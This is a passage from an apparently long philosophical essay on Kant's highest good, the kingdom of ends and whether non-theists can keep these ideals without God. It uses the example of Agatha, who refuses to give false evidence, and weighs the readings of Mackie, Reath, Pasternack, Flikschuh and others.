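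Kahn also finds signs that Kant noticed the gap. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant says that practical reason "extends itself beyond" the moral law when it commands people to make the highest good their final end. If so, a person should be able to keep the law without adopting that end, even though reason commands it. Kahn thinks Kant gave up this argument for God around 1800 and tried to base one on conscience instead.

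### Promoting a goal and completing it

A duty to promote the highest good supports Kant's argument for God only if the complete highest good must be possible. J. L. Mackie, in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), considers this step the argument's most glaring weakness. If people ought to seek to promote the highest good, it follows that they can seek to promote it, and perhaps that they can have some success, but not that they can fully achieve it. Mackie points out that it is rational to try to improve the condition of human life as long as some improvement is possible, even without any hope of making it perfect. Kant's own wording supports this objection, because he describes the duty as one of realising the highest good "to the utmost of our power". If the duty extends only as far as people's power, it implies nothing about what lies beyond that power.

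The second premise can therefore be read in two ways. It may mean that people must be able to promote the highest good to some extent. This is true, but the example of a neighbour bringing Agatha's children some soup is enough to show it, with no appeal to theology. Or it may mean that the highest good must be able to exist in full. Kant needs this second reading to argue for God's existence, but the duty to promote the highest good does not support it.

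A defender of Kant could object that some projects, such as building a bridge, are pointless unless somebody can finish them. But promoting happiness is worthwhile even when it is incomplete, because the children are better off for having eaten, whatever happens to everyone else. The objection is stronger against someone who insists that happiness must be exactly proportional to virtue, since feeding people without knowing what they deserve may make the two less proportional. This gives a secular Kantian another reason to do without proportionality.

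Mackie also argues, less convincingly, that even if the highest good had to be fully possible, this would require only that God *might* exist, since an actual God would make it actual as well as possible. That would be right if Kant meant logical possibility, but he is concerned with what can happen in the world as it is. For example, whether a patient can survive an operation depends on whether the hospital has a surgeon, not on whether it might have had one.

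Marcus Willaschek questions the second premise differently, by asking whether people who pursue an end have to believe that they can achieve it. He imagines a student who has hardly prepared for a test. The student does not believe that he will pass, and is not even sure that he can, but he does his best. His effort would be irrational only if he were convinced that he could not pass.

According to Kahn, Willaschek himself thinks this makes little difference to Kant's argument, because we can conceive of the highest good as practically possible only if the world has an intelligible author. But it matters more to an agnostic. If Agatha has no view about God, she can pursue even the complete highest good in the way the student pursues his fifty marks, and Wood cannot accuse her of incoherence. A convinced atheist who agrees with Kant that only God could bring about the highest good is in a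 harder position, because she believes it is impossible. She can still promote it in part, as Mackie suggests, or question whether only God could bring it about.

### Can a duty settle what the world is like?

Mackie's broader objection is that the argument runs in the wrong direction. What people ought to do depends on the facts, so they have to find out the facts first. He imagines a general who accepts that if the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength, his army must withdraw or be wiped out. The general also believes that he must not let the army be wiped out and must not withdraw, because withdrawing would let down his allies. He concludes that the enemy is not advancing in overwhelming strength. His conclusion follows from his premises, but no sane officer would stop watching for the enemy because of it. If he has reason to think the enemy is coming in such strength, he has reason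 to doubt that he can keep both commitments. In the same way, doubt about whether the highest good is possible ought to weaken the supposed duty to achieve it.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had taken the same view of an argument of his own, which Mackie discusses. Sidgwick thought that people always have most reason to do what is best for themselves, that they always have most reason to do what morality requires, and that the two always coincide only if something like a god governs the universe. Together, these claims imply that something like a god governs the universe. Sidgwick accepted all three but refused to draw the conclusion, preferring to admit that practical reason contains an unresolved conflict. He said he could not imagine believing something for practical purposes without theoretical grounds, except as "momentary half-wilful irrationality".

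It is sometimes reasonable to argue from a task to its possibility. A student asked to prove a theorem in an exam can infer that the theorem has a proof, because examiners usually check. Kant trusts reason as the student trusts her examiner, but he also argues in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that reason produces illusions when it looks for something unconditioned in theoretical matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why the same search should succeed in practical matters, and locates Kant's answer in his claim that the moral law would be false if the highest good were impossible. His argument therefore depends heavily on that claim.

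Thomas Wizenmann made a similar objection in the journal *Deutsches Museum* in February 1787. He denied that anyone can infer from a need that the thing needed exists. His example was a man in love who dreams up an ideal of beauty and concludes that a woman who fits it must live somewhere. Kant replied in a footnote to the *Critique of Practical Reason*. He agreed about the lover, because the lover's need comes from inclination, but argued that the need for God comes from the moral law, which binds every rational being. In his view, everyone has a duty to realise the highest good as far as they can, so it must be possible, and everyone must assume whatever makes it possible.

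This answers part of the objection. The lover has a private fantasy, while Kant is describing a need that every moral agent would share, including those who would rather there were no God. But a need that comes from duty can go unmet like any other. Suppose a doctor has a duty to treat a man whom a snake has bitten. She needs antivenom because of her duty, not because of any wish of her own, but there may be none. In that case, her duty is to do what she can without it. Kant would say that the duty to promote the highest good, unlike hers, is unconditional, so circumstances cannot reduce it. But the dispute is about whether anyone has an unconditional duty that requires the *complete* highest good to be possible. Mackie says that the reply to Wizenmann "merely repeats the original argument", and he seems to be right on this point.

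None of this weakens the duty not to lie. The doctor's duty shrinks because she lacks what she needs to carry it out. Agatha did refuse, and she needed only her own will to do so.

### Could anything else make it possible?

Kant later weakens the third premise. After claiming that the highest good is impossible in the ordinary course of nature, he explains that he meant this subjectively. Human reason cannot conceive how natural laws alone would match happiness to virtue so exactly, but it cannot prove that they would not. Since theoretical reason leaves the matter open, people can choose how to think of it, and Kant thinks the interests of morality favour assuming a wise author of the world.

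So "only God makes the highest good possible" means something like "we can only picture it with God". Englert and Chignell point out that Kant does little in the second *Critique* to exclude a lesser god, a group of such gods or an impersonal moral order. One could also accept that the highest good is possible without explaining how. When Kant praises Christian ethics, he says it lets people who have done their best hope for help with the rest, "whether we know how this may be or not". He presumably has God in mind, but an agnostic could say the same.

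### Would the moral law still bind?

In setting out the antinomy, Kant says that the moral law depends on the highest good. If so, rejecting any of his premises would risk undermining the moral law. Two years later, in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), he writes the opposite. He asks whether someone who cannot convince himself that God exists may regard himself as free from duty, and answers "No!" Every rational being would still be "forever strictly bound". As Englert and Chignell report the passage, the unbeliever would have to give up only the aim of realising the final end.

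The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an explicit renunciation of the earlier claim. The principle behind the later passage does contradict the earlier one, though the two passages may be about different situations. The earlier passage is about what follows if the highest good really is impossible, and the later one is about a person who merely fails to be convinced of God. His doubts do not make the highest good impossible, so they need not release him from any duty. But Kant's reason in the later passage is that moral laws "command unconditionally without regard to ends". If that is true, even the real impossibility of an end could not make them false.

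The later view also fits better with the rest of the earlier book. There Kant says that obligation rests on the autonomy of reason, not on God, and that the moral law "needs no further support by theoretical views" to bind people. So he should not have said that the moral law would be false if the highest good were impossible. A non-theist can hold him to his considered position, which implies that Agatha was right to refuse, whatever the universe is like. Kant can then no longer argue for God by warning that the moral law would otherwise be false. He can still say, as he does in the later book, that people who expect nothing to come of their efforts may lose heart, but that concerns their resolve, not whether they have duties.

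A non-theist does best to reject the second of the three premises, read as requiring that the complete highest good be possible. Rejecting the first outright would mean giving up the idea that people should work for a world in which they are both good and happy, which is worth keeping and does not depend on God. A non-theist who rejects only the third must explain what besides God could make the complete highest good possible, including for people who die in prison before anything improves. Someone who rejects the second can leave that question open and say that people ought to promote virtue in themselves and happiness in others as far as they are able, and that they plainly are able to some extent.

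The non-theist does lose the assurance Kant wanted the duty to justify, that happiness would eventually reach people like Agatha. A duty to do what one can doesn't justify that assurance. It does give Agatha a claim on her neighbours, who can hide her children or find them food, though they may be too frightened to do either.

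## What does the kingdom of ends promise to someone who acts well?

In Kant's kingdom of ends, Agatha's neighbours would not be too frightened to help her, because the official would be doing his duty too. But in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant sets out this kingdom, he does not promise that people who act well will one day live in it. He drew on an older idea that did include such a promise. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had contrasted a kingdom of nature, whose members can expect only what the ordinary course of events brings them, with a kingdom of grace under God's government. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, published four years before the *Groundwork*, Kant says that all happiness awaits us in the kingdom of grace, except so far as we reduce our share by being unworthy of it.

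### Laws, members and a head

Kant defines a kingdom as a systematic union of rational beings under common laws. He arrives at a kingdom of *ends* by leaving aside the personal differences between these beings and the content of their private ends. The result is a whole containing the persons, each of whom is an end, and whatever ends each of them may set. One tenant may want quiet while the tenant upstairs wants to learn the trombone. In a kingdom of ends, neither aim is favoured, but both tenants must pursue what they want under a rule that either could have laid down, perhaps one against practising after eight.

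Members of the kingdom of ends make the laws they obey by acting on maxims that could hold for everyone, so Agatha can make these laws alone in her kitchen. Kant thinks earlier moral philosophers failed because they saw that duty subjects people to laws but not that people make these laws themselves. If a law came entirely from someone else, a person would need another interest in obeying it, such as fear or hope of reward, so the law would be only a hypothetical imperative.

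The kingdom also has a head, who gives laws without being subject to anyone else's will. Only a fully independent being, with no needs and enough power to do whatever it wills, could be the head. No human being qualifies, and Kant evidently has God in mind. Duty applies equally to all members but not to the head, who has no wants that could conflict with the law.

God has a surprisingly small role in the kingdom of ends. In *Kant, Divinity, and Autonomy*, Insole observes that to a traditional theologian, Kant's God must seem to stand "awkwardly on the outskirts" of the ideal moral community or to disappear into it. In Christian thought, the final goal of human life is to know and love God, but in Kant's community the relations that matter are between moral agents, of whom God is the ideal instance. Insole is certain that Kant believed in God and does not offer this as a secular reading. Still,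 it helps to explain how an atheist could leave the kingdom without a head and keep the same laws for its members.

### Price and dignity

In the kingdom of ends, everything has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something else could replace it, and a dignity if nothing could. Skill and hard work have a market price. Wit and a lively imagination have what Kant calls an affective price, because people enjoy them without needing them. Kant's examples of what has dignity are keeping promises and helping others on principle. He says humanity also has dignity so far as it is capable of morality, which includes both the official and Agatha.

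Kant's distinction between dignity and price implies that dignity cannot compensate Agatha for her lost comfort, as if she had gained something worth more. He says that nobody can bring dignity into a calculation with price without, as it were, assaulting its holiness. If no amount of comfort could compensate Agatha for betraying her neighbour, then having kept faith with her neighbour cannot compensate her for the lost comfort, because neither can be measured against the other.

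In *Dignity and the formula of humanity*, Sensen argues that Kant uses "dignity" to mean an elevated position, as when he speaks of the dignity of a monarch. Commentators usually take the word to mean an absolute inner value that every human being possesses. On Sensen's reading, saying that morality has dignity means that its demands rank above all others. Agatha can use this ranking to decide what to put first, but it doesn't ensure that her flat will be heated.

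### The two gaps

Kant says that the kingdom of ends would become actual if everyone followed the maxims that the categorical imperative prescribes. But a person who follows them scrupulously cannot count on everyone else to do the same, or on nature to work in harmony with him and favour his "expectation of happiness".

Agatha's misfortune comes from another person's conduct, not from nature. She would be at home with her children if the official had behaved decently. When a farmer who keeps every promise loses his crop to hail, the cause is nature. Either kind of misfortune can occur without the other, since honest people may live on bad soil and a tyrant may rule a fertile valley.

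As Kant words it, the kingdom of ends becomes actual when everyone follows the right maxims, and this condition doesn't include good weather. So it seems that a whole world of honest farmers would be a kingdom of ends even in a year of famine. The famine would frustrate most of the private ends that the kingdom is supposed to connect in a system, but ends can fit together without being achieved. The farmer's wish for a good harvest obstructs nobody, and his neighbours would help him with it if they could. The wish is just as suitable for the kingdom if hail ruins the harvest. Even in an actual kingdom, then, a member could rely on other people to respect and support her ends, but not on achieving them.

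Despite both gaps, Kant says that the law "still remains in full force, because it commands categorically". It requires each person to act on the maxims of a lawmaking member of a "merely possible" kingdom. If this duty lapsed whenever other people failed in theirs, it would be conditional, like a trader's obligation to deliver goods, which ends when the customer stops paying. But Agatha's duty not to use her neighbour as a mere tool was never part of a bargain, so she still has it although she suspects that the neighbour would betray her.

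The command to act as a member of a possible kingdom of ends concerns the maxims on which a person acts, and a maxim can allow for the fact that some people are dangerous. Everyone could accept a principle of locking doors against burglars, but not the official's principle of extorting false evidence. A person can therefore follow the command without pretending that the kingdom exists. Someone who did pretend this would leave her front door unlocked and tell the official where her neighbour was hiding, since no official in a kingdom of ends could mean harm.

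Kant also considers what would change if a single head united the kingdom of ends with the kingdom of nature. The kingdom of ends would no longer be a mere idea, and people would gain a strong incentive to follow its maxims. But the maxims would have no more inner worth than before, and the head would still have to judge people only by their selfless conduct. Kant admits it is paradoxical that respect for a mere idea must govern the will without fail, although the person gets no advantage from it. If he is right, God could close both gaps and greatly improve Agatha's prospects without giving her a better reason to refuse.

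### How morality could reward itself

The *Critique of Pure Reason* contains an earlier version of this ideal, in which Kant makes a larger claim about happiness. He describes a moral world, meaning the world so far as it accords with all moral laws. In it, people's freedom, "partly inspired and partly restricted by moral laws", would itself cause general happiness, because rational beings would produce their own lasting well-being and everyone else's. He calls this a system of "self-rewarding morality". He does not explain in detail how it would work, but the duties in the *Groundwork* explain most of it.

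First, if everyone obeys the moral law's restrictions, nobody robs, threatens or deceives anyone else, so nobody's permissible ends are obstructed in those ways. Agatha, for example, keeps her home. People also benefit indirectly, because those who used to spend their days informing, or guarding against informers, can do something more useful.

People also have a duty to further one another's ends, so leaving one another alone is not enough. Agatha's neighbour minds the children while Agatha works, and Agatha mends the neighbour's coat. Such help does more good when people can rely on it. A farmer who knows that others will feed his family after a bad harvest can try a crop that usually yields more but sometimes fails.

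Common principles also stop people's efforts from colliding. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *freedom of the will and the highest good* makes this the centre of Kant's argument. Virtue coordinates people's pursuit of their ends, and happiness comes from achieving ends, so under ideal circumstances the greatest virtue would produce the greatest happiness. (This is also the passage in which Reath finds the happiness of all resulting from the virtue of all, an idea that matters later for secular versions of the highest good.)

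Morality is "self-rewarding" only for everyone taken together, not for each person separately. Most of Agatha's reward would come from other people's virtue, as in Kleingeld's world of mutual help. Kant accordingly makes the system depend on everyone's doing what they ought, as if all their actions came from one supreme will that included every private will. When some people fail to do what they ought, the rest still produce benefits, but nothing ensures that they receive any.

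### Illness, accident and scarcity

When Kant describes the moral world, he leaves out the hindrances to morality, by which he means the desires that tempt people to do wrong. But even if everyone acted well, people could still get malaria. About a page earlier, Kant himself says that moral principles can produce free actions but not laws of nature. It is therefore hard to see how he can move from everyone's virtue to everyone's lasting well-being, unless he assumes that natural conditions will also be favorable.

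How much unhappiness would remain depends on its cause. Agatha's would disappear, since wrongdoing caused it. Much hunger would also disappear, wherever food exists but nobody sends it. Universal virtue would help less in a severe drought, because there would be too little water even if people shared it fairly. It would do almost nothing about an incurable disease, beyond giving the patient good company.

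Some disappointments can happen without bad luck from nature. Two people may apply honestly for the same job, or fall in love with the same person, and one of them must lose. A conscientious doctor may misread a scan. Caring about one another may also make people grieve more when someone dies.

In the long run, the moral world would probably do better than this suggests. People who took each other's ends seriously would put a great deal of effort into vaccines and flood defences, and they would not spend money on secret police. Closing the gap of other people would therefore also narrow the gap of nature. How much it would narrow depends on medicine and engineering, and we can't work that out in advance by moral argument.

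The suffering that remained if everyone acted well would also fall unevenly. If everyone is fully virtuous, everyone is equally worthy of happiness, but a woman with severe arthritis will be less happy than her healthy sister. So universal virtue would not produce the exact proportion between virtue and happiness that Kant attributes to the moral world. He can defend the weaker claim that if everyone acted well, people would be much happier than they are now, because they would stop causing suffering and would relieve what they could.

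Kant knew that the condition does not hold. In 1781 he concludes that because the law binds each person even when others break it, neither nature nor the actions themselves determine how far good conduct will lead to happiness. He therefore turns to God and a future life, as he does again in the second *Critique*. In 1781 he also claims that without them moral ideas would be objects of "approval and admiration, but not springs of purpose and action", a view of motivation he had dropped by the time of the *Groundwork*. A non-theist can reject both the appeal to God and a future life and this view of motivation, and still keep Kant's account of how people would make one another happy.

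### A test, a relationship or an invisible order?

Commentators disagree about what sort of ideal the kingdom is, and so about how a person can use it. The American philosopher Thomas Hill treats it as a test for moral rules. On his view, a rule is acceptable if rational lawmakers would adopt it when they set aside their personal differences and regarded every member as an end. They would not adopt a rule that let officials extort false evidence, because a lawmaker could favour it only by thinking of himself as an official.

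This makes the ideal usable in ordinary deliberation, but lawmakers who assumed that everyone would obey might write no rules about courts, self-defence or resisting threats, because nobody would need them. Such a code would be useless to Agatha, so the lawmakers have to know that their rules will apply among people who sometimes break them. Agatha can then use the test to work out which rules to follow, but the test no longer describes a world in which following them makes everybody happy.

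Christine Korsgaard connects the kingdom more closely with how people treat each other. On her view, regarding others as fellow members means extending the reciprocity that citizens owe each other in public to one's private choices and attitudes. I must be able to share your reasons, and I must choose ends that you could share. People in this relation can hold one another to account. If Agatha's neighbour asks what she told the official, Agatha owes her an answer, and if the neighbour later refuses to take in the children, Agatha can ask her why.

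Two people can have this reciprocal relation even while their other neighbours inform on each other, so a small part of the kingdom of ends can exist before the whole does. This may be the most the ideal offers Agatha in practice. A neighbour who shares her ends might make her life better, but she cannot create that reciprocity just by acting well, because it also depends on the neighbour.

Flikschuh, in *Kant's kingdom of ends* (2010), objects that readings of this kind make the kingdom semi-political. Flikschuh quotes Korsgaard as saying that a person's ends must be "subject to the vote of all", and replies that Kant doesn't mention a vote, citizens or anyone joining the kingdom. On Flikschuh's reading, each person gives the moral law to himself alone, on behalf of rational nature in general, and is bound by it whether or not others do the same. The kingdom is a metaphysical ideal, an order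 of good wills that nobody can observe, with God as the principle that unites them. Agatha helps to bring it about whenever she acts on a good maxim, even if nothing in the visible world improves.

Flikschuh adds that a state could not use this ideal as a blueprint. A state can force the official to stop threatening witnesses, but not to do so for the right reason, and the kingdom consists of people who act for the right reasons. Governments that try to compel virtue become despotic. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to expect better laws alone to produce a kingdom of ends.

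Others take the political language more seriously. Thorpe, in *Kant's Moral Idealism*, argues that we can conceive of a kingdom of ends only as a political community under juridical laws, the kind that courts apply. *All Kings in the Kingdom of Ends?* rejects the view that sovereignty in the kingdom belongs to God alone, because the point of the model is for people to think of themselves as sharing that sovereignty. Kant's text partly supports both sides. Every rational being must regard itself as a lawgiver, which favours shared sovereignty, but only a being without needs can be head, so being a lawgiver is not enough to make someone head.

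Flikschuh's reading fits less well with a footnote in which Kant calls the kingdom a practical idea for bringing about something that "does not exist" but that our conduct can make actual. Kant also says in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that the idea of a moral world can and should influence the world of the senses. If Agatha had already done all that the ideal requires by refusing, it would be hard to explain why the kingdom still depends on everyone else. Flikschuh can rightly reply that Agatha's refusal completes her own part in the kingdom, but her part alone doesn't make the kingdom actual.

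For a non-theist, the choice of reading matters most for the role of the kingdom's head. On Flikschuh's reading, faith in God as head assures the members that their efforts are not futile, even when all the evidence suggests that they are. God does not make the moral law for them or coerce them into obeying it. A non-theist who leaves the position of head empty has to do without this assurance. On Hill's and Korsgaard's readings, the assurance was never part of the ideal. Hill treats the ideal as a test for rules, which works whether or not anybody passes it, and Korsgaard treats it as friendship, which requires only the friends.

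On any of these readings, the ideal gives Agatha a standard of conduct and a conditional claim about happiness. She can tell the official that he is acting on a rule no lawmaker in the kingdom would adopt. She can also tell him, correctly, that if everyone behaved as she does, hardly anybody would suffer as her family is about to. Neither statement predicts what will happen, and the official could agree with both and still have her arrested.

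## Can people achieve the highest good themselves, without God?

The official who threatens Agatha could agree that nearly everyone would be happier if nobody behaved as he does, and still refuse to change before others do. Some Kantians respond by treating a world of good and happy people as something for humans to build over many generations, through courts, schools and other institutions. Reath calls this the secular conception of the highest good, as opposed to the theological conception, in which God brings it about in another world.

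Reath distinguishes the secular goal from the theological one by asking whether a person could describe it without mentioning God or an afterlife. A person could describe a country where witnesses tell the truth and neighbours share their food, but could not explain how the dead come to receive the happiness they deserve without bringing in something of the kind. The test applies to the goal, not to the beliefs of the people pursuing it. On Reath's account, Kant himself thought that people could not seriously expect to reach even the secular goal unless a moral author of the world had arranged the laws of history in its favour.

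The goal is everyone's moral perfection and the satisfaction of everyone's permissible ends, the two aims that Reath prefers to proportionality. Proportionality alone would not make a goal theological, because institutions could in theory reward virtue in this world, even if they did it badly. Reath thinks a goal always requires God if every individual must eventually take part in it, because a great many people are already dead.

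Reath also finds the theological conception hard to live by. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant tells people to work for the highest good in this world but places its completion in another. They would be striving for something they have no reason to think possible here, and relying on the next world to supply what is missing. Someone who believed this might reasonably care less about what her efforts achieve now.

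The American political philosopher John Rawls, one of Reath's doctoral advisers, wanted a more drastic change. According to Pasternack's *Restoring Kant's Conception of the Highest Good* (2017), Rawls doubted that anyone could make Kant's theology consistent with his moral philosophy. He proposed replacing the theology with the "secular ideal of a possible realm of ends" that people can realise in the natural world. ("Realm of ends" and "kingdom of ends" translate the same German term.) The ideal that Agatha could use as a standard for her own conduct then describes the society she and others should try to create.

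Yirmiyahu Yovel had already given the highest good a place in history in *Kant and the Philosophy of History* (1980). He thinks Kant at first pictured it as a separate world and from 1790 onwards as the perfected state of this one. According to Brown, in *Kant's Politics of the Highest Good*, Yovel also thinks that Kant then replaced happiness in the ideal with something broader, the gradual embodiment of freedom in politics, law and education. Brown objects that every later definition Kant gives still includes happiness. A secular Kantian has a further reason to prefer Reath's version, because Agatha could not gain any happiness, even indirectly, from a goal that left it out.

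### Whose conduct and whose happiness?

On Reath's version, as in Kant's self-rewarding morality, everyone's happiness results from everyone's conduct. A person's virtue has "no particular connection" with that person's own happiness. Suppose three hundred villagers can get rid of malaria by draining a marsh. If they all dig, they will all be healthier, but each villager's health depends almost entirely on what the others do. A man who stays at home while the others dig will be as healthy as they are, and a woman who digs alone will be no healthier than before.

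This matters a great deal until everyone is virtuous, and hardly at all after that, because then everyone contributes. By refusing to lie, Agatha makes it slightly easier for people in her town to trust a witness. The benefit goes to anyone who needs an honest witness, including the official if he falls out of favour, and her own share is tiny.

On the secular conception, therefore, Agatha has no guarantee that acting well will lead to happiness. There isn't even a general tendency for it to do so, because the conception covers only what happens when people in general act well, not how those who act well fare among those who don't.

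Reath adds another reason to Kant's own for expecting that people would be happy if everyone were virtuous, because they would come to want different things. They would be less drawn to aims that set them against others, and more willing to accept a settlement that went against them if it followed principles everyone knew. A man who wants to be the richest in the village can be satisfied only if everyone else is poorer, but if he comes to want a good orchard instead, his neighbours can have orchards too.

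### What institutions add

In 1781, Kant seems to have thought that general happiness would follow if each person did his own duty. Reath notes that Kant said nothing at the time about how people would coordinate their efforts. Twelve years later, in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*, Kant argues that separate efforts are not enough. People also need what he calls an ethical commonwealth (or ethical community), a society under laws of virtue that nobody enforces.

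Kant's argument starts with someone who has already resolved to put morality before self-interest. Such a person is still in constant danger of relapse, and Kant thinks much of the danger comes from other people. He says that human beings "mutually corrupt" one another's moral dispositions as soon as they live together, even if none of them is wicked or sets a bad example.

Pasternack explains this through Kant's view that people measure their own worth by comparison. They want others to think well of them and fear that others will look down on them. Ordinary life often provokes this fear, as when one applicant gets a permanent post while the rest stay on temporary contracts, or when someone finds love while a former partner looks on. Two honest clerks who want the same promotion may each begin to slant their reports, though neither would have done so alone. Because the problem comes from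 their rivalry, neither can solve it just by trying harder to be good.

Kant concludes that people must unite to resist evil. He calls this a unique kind of duty, which the human race owes to itself. Pasternack thinks the union works by giving its members an aim that nobody achieves at another's expense. If one clerk becomes more honest, the other loses nothing. Reath adds that institutions educate people morally, and that a person's resolve is stronger when it has public support and she can count on others to do their part.

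Pasternack holds that the union exists for the sake of virtue, and that any happiness it brings is a side effect. Brown replies that virtue, for Kant, includes making other people's happiness one's own end, so a society of people trying to be virtuous must also be trying to make others happy. Brown is surely right, because a congregation that resisted envy but let its sick members go hungry would have misunderstood its purpose.

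Kant warns legislators against using coercion to establish a society with ethical ends, but he also says that people could never create an ethical commonwealth without a political one as its foundation. Brown explains why with the example of a slave who may not leave the house and has no time of her own, and so can hardly carry out Kant's duty to develop her talents, let alone found an association. The state's task is to secure the freedom of action people need to pursue private aims or shared moral ones. Taylor (2010), in *Kant's Political Religion*, extends the point to relations between states and counts republican government and lasting peace among the necessary conditions of ethical community.

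Agatha's country lacks this foundation. If she and her neighbours promised always to tell one another the truth, any informer who joined them would obtain a list of names.

Institutions also face the limit that Flikschuh set for the state, because they can change what people do more easily than why they do it. Kant seems to have accepted this. Englert and Chignell cite a late work, *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), in which he expects the number of good deeds to grow, perhaps without any enlargement of humanity's "moral foundation". Critics of the secular conception tend to ask how human beings could produce the happiness that the highest good requires, but if Kant was right, the moral perfection it requires is at least as doubtful. A well-run state could keep its citizens safe and fed while most of them obeyed the law from habit or fear of a fine, and they would then have much of the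 happiness without the virtue.

### Did Kant hold the secular conception?

Reath argues that the secular conception becomes dominant in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790) and later works. There Kant speaks of the highest good "in the world", which people must strive to attain. He also describes it as a union of universal happiness with the strictest morality, without mentioning proportion. Reath concedes that both conceptions appear in nearly every relevant text and that Kant never completely gave up the theological one.

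Pasternack thinks that even this claims too much, and notes that the section on immortality in the second *Critique* also opens by placing the highest good "in the world", although the section is about endless progress after death. In the first *Critique*, Kant had distinguished "world", which can cover everything that exists, from "nature", which covers only what people can experience.

Kant's failure to mention proportion in a few passages does not show that he had rejected it. In his essay *On the Common Saying* (1793), he describes the highest good as universal happiness combined with the purest morality. Reath cites this passage as evidence that Kant had rejected proportion, but Kant's footnote to it explains that the highest good offers no prospect of happiness as such, only of a proportion between happiness and worthiness.

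O'Connell removes more of the apparent conflict by arguing that the greatest possible virtue and happiness follow from happiness in proportion to virtue. A simple reconstruction is that if happiness should match virtue, and everyone ought to be as virtuous as possible, then in the best case everyone is fully virtuous and fully happy. On this view, Kant could describe the highest good either way without having changed his mind.

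The ethical commonwealth is also poor evidence for a secular turn. In a heading in that part of the *Religion*, Kant states that human beings can realise the idea of a people of God only in the form of a church. He also says there that they can hope for the founding of such a people "only from God himself". God must be the commonwealth's lawgiver because its laws concern motives, which only God can see.

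Frederick Beiser goes further than Pasternack in "Moral Faith and the Highest Good" (2006). According to Brown, Beiser takes Kant's highest good to be a moralised version of Augustine's city of God, the community of the saved. Beiser thinks a secular reading is utterly contrary to Kant's intention, and denies that the highest good is a political ideal at all. Pasternack's 2025 book, *Kant's Highest Good: From Practical Reason to Rational Faith*, continues the theological reading, as its subtitle suggests. According to the notice on hegelpd, it also examines the German Enlightenment texts that helped to shape Kant's idea.

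Kant's texts strongly favor Pasternack's position. Kant never says that human beings could complete the highest good by themselves, and he denies it several times, early and late. Beiser's denial that the highest good is a political ideal is harder to accept. Brown points out that Kant brings up the highest good in all his major political works and describes the duty to promote it as one that people can carry out only together.

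Brown therefore takes the middle position that the highest good is both political and theological. People have a duty to promote it by creating free states and, within them, churches devoted to good conduct, but they cannot complete it because they can neither become perfectly virtuous nor make happiness match virtue. Kant makes a similar distinction between the invisible church, which is the ideal union of all upright people under God, and the visible churches that try to represent it. He praises these attempts but thinks that anyone who mistakes a visible church for the kingdom of God is under a "religious illusion".

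### What may a secular Kantian hold?

Secular Kantians can keep the highest good as a goal even if they are wrong about what Kant meant. Pasternack does not object to a secular alternative, as long as nobody attributes it to Kant. Its supporters then need to show that the goal follows from duties they accept. They can do so because Kant's list of duties includes improving one's own character and promoting other people's happiness.

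Pasternack then renews Beck's objection. He suspects that the secular highest good is just a name for a group of ordinary social duties. But some of what it requires is easy to miss when considering a person's duties one at a time. Everyone on Agatha's street could be scrupulously honest in private and still not have an independent court, because a court requires people to agree on rules, pay judges and protect them. Pasternack would say that the court is only a means to ends people already have a duty to pursue. That is true, but when a means takes thousands of people and several decades, they have plenty to do that they would not otherwise have thought of as their duty.

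Allen Wood, whose objections Pasternack discusses, thinks an ethical commonwealth should be open to unbelievers, because a religious test for membership would defeat the purpose of a union meant for all humanity. He attributes Kant's preference for churches to the way the Enlightenment developed in Germany. Pasternack answers that the preference rests on an argument. Kant says that people cannot know whether such a union is in their power. Someone who thinks human beings are deeply corrupt may conclude that it isn't and give up, unless she trusts that God will help if help is necessary. Pasternack compares this help to parents paying for a student's education, which makes the degree possible, though the student still has to do the learning.

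Trust in God could certainly keep some people going. But even if nobody knows whether the union is possible, people can still try to form it, since they often start things without knowing whether they can succeed. The founders of a trade union or a lifeboat service do not first establish that people are capable of making it work. Kant says that each person must act as if everything depended on him. Pasternack ends by suggesting that the two sides really disagree about how much human beings can improve morally, and perhaps hardly at all about God. If so, history and psychology are relevant to the dispute, and close reading of Kant will not settle it.

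Most secular Kantians will probably want Brown's position without the God who completes the work. They can agree with Mackie that partial improvement is worth having, but they must still explain in what sense they are aiming at the whole highest good. Wood thinks a novice playing the world chess champion cannot sensibly aim to win, but can aim to last thirty moves. Taylor grants this and suggests a weaker sense of "end" as a standard to approach. Such a standard must be attractive and give direction to people's efforts, they must be able to move towards it, and being nearer to it must be better than being further away, other things being equal. In this sense, a moderately talented runner can train for a four-minute mile, and her times will improve although she never runs one.

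Kant himself uses the weaker sense. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he calls perpetual peace, the final goal of all law between nations, "an unachievable idea", but says that states still have a duty to keep approaching it. Taylor sees that this threatens Kant's argument for God. If people can aim at peace without believing that they will reach it, they could aim at the highest good in the same way, a result that a secular Kantian can welcome.

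### People who work and never benefit

Even if the work succeeds and Agatha's country is as just as human beings can make it three centuries from now, she will have been dead for most of that time. In his *Idea for a Universal History* (1784), Kant compares history to a building. Each generation adds a stage, and only the last will have "the good fortune to dwell" in it. Reath admits that this might seem unfair but notes that Kant was willing to accept it, though he found it disconcerting.

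Englert and Chignell object that such a goal is not the *highest* good, because a world in which every individual shared the happiness would be better than one in which only the latest individuals did. Brown makes the objection more precise with Kant's definition of the complete good. If even one person is left out, a better state of affairs is conceivable, so the original was not complete. Englert and Chignell therefore propose a two-stage view in which people begin the work together in this world and everyone enjoys the result in the next.

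The objection is right about the best conceivable world. But the second stage isn't available to someone who doesn't expect a next world, and the best world people can bring about is still worth working for. Perhaps she should stop calling that world the highest good without qualification.

The unfairness is more troubling, because Kantians object to using people as mere means, and the builders in Kant's picture seem to be used that way. But the picture leaves out the builders' own ends. Reath's goal is to satisfy everyone's permissible ends, those of the living as much as those of their descendants, so a government that starved one generation to enrich the next would be acting against it. Agatha also isn't used as a mere means when she refuses to lie, since she acts on her own judgement and for her neighbour's sake.

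Some of her ends may also be achieved after her death, such as her children's safety and the clearing of her neighbour's name. If happiness is the satisfaction of a person's desires, as Kant says in the *Groundwork*, she might gain a little of it posthumously. On his other definition, which requires her to be aware that her life is pleasant, she gains nothing. Most people would think the second definition closer to the truth here. The secular conception can rule out deliberately sacrificing earlier generations, but it offers no way to repay them.

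### Disease and disaster

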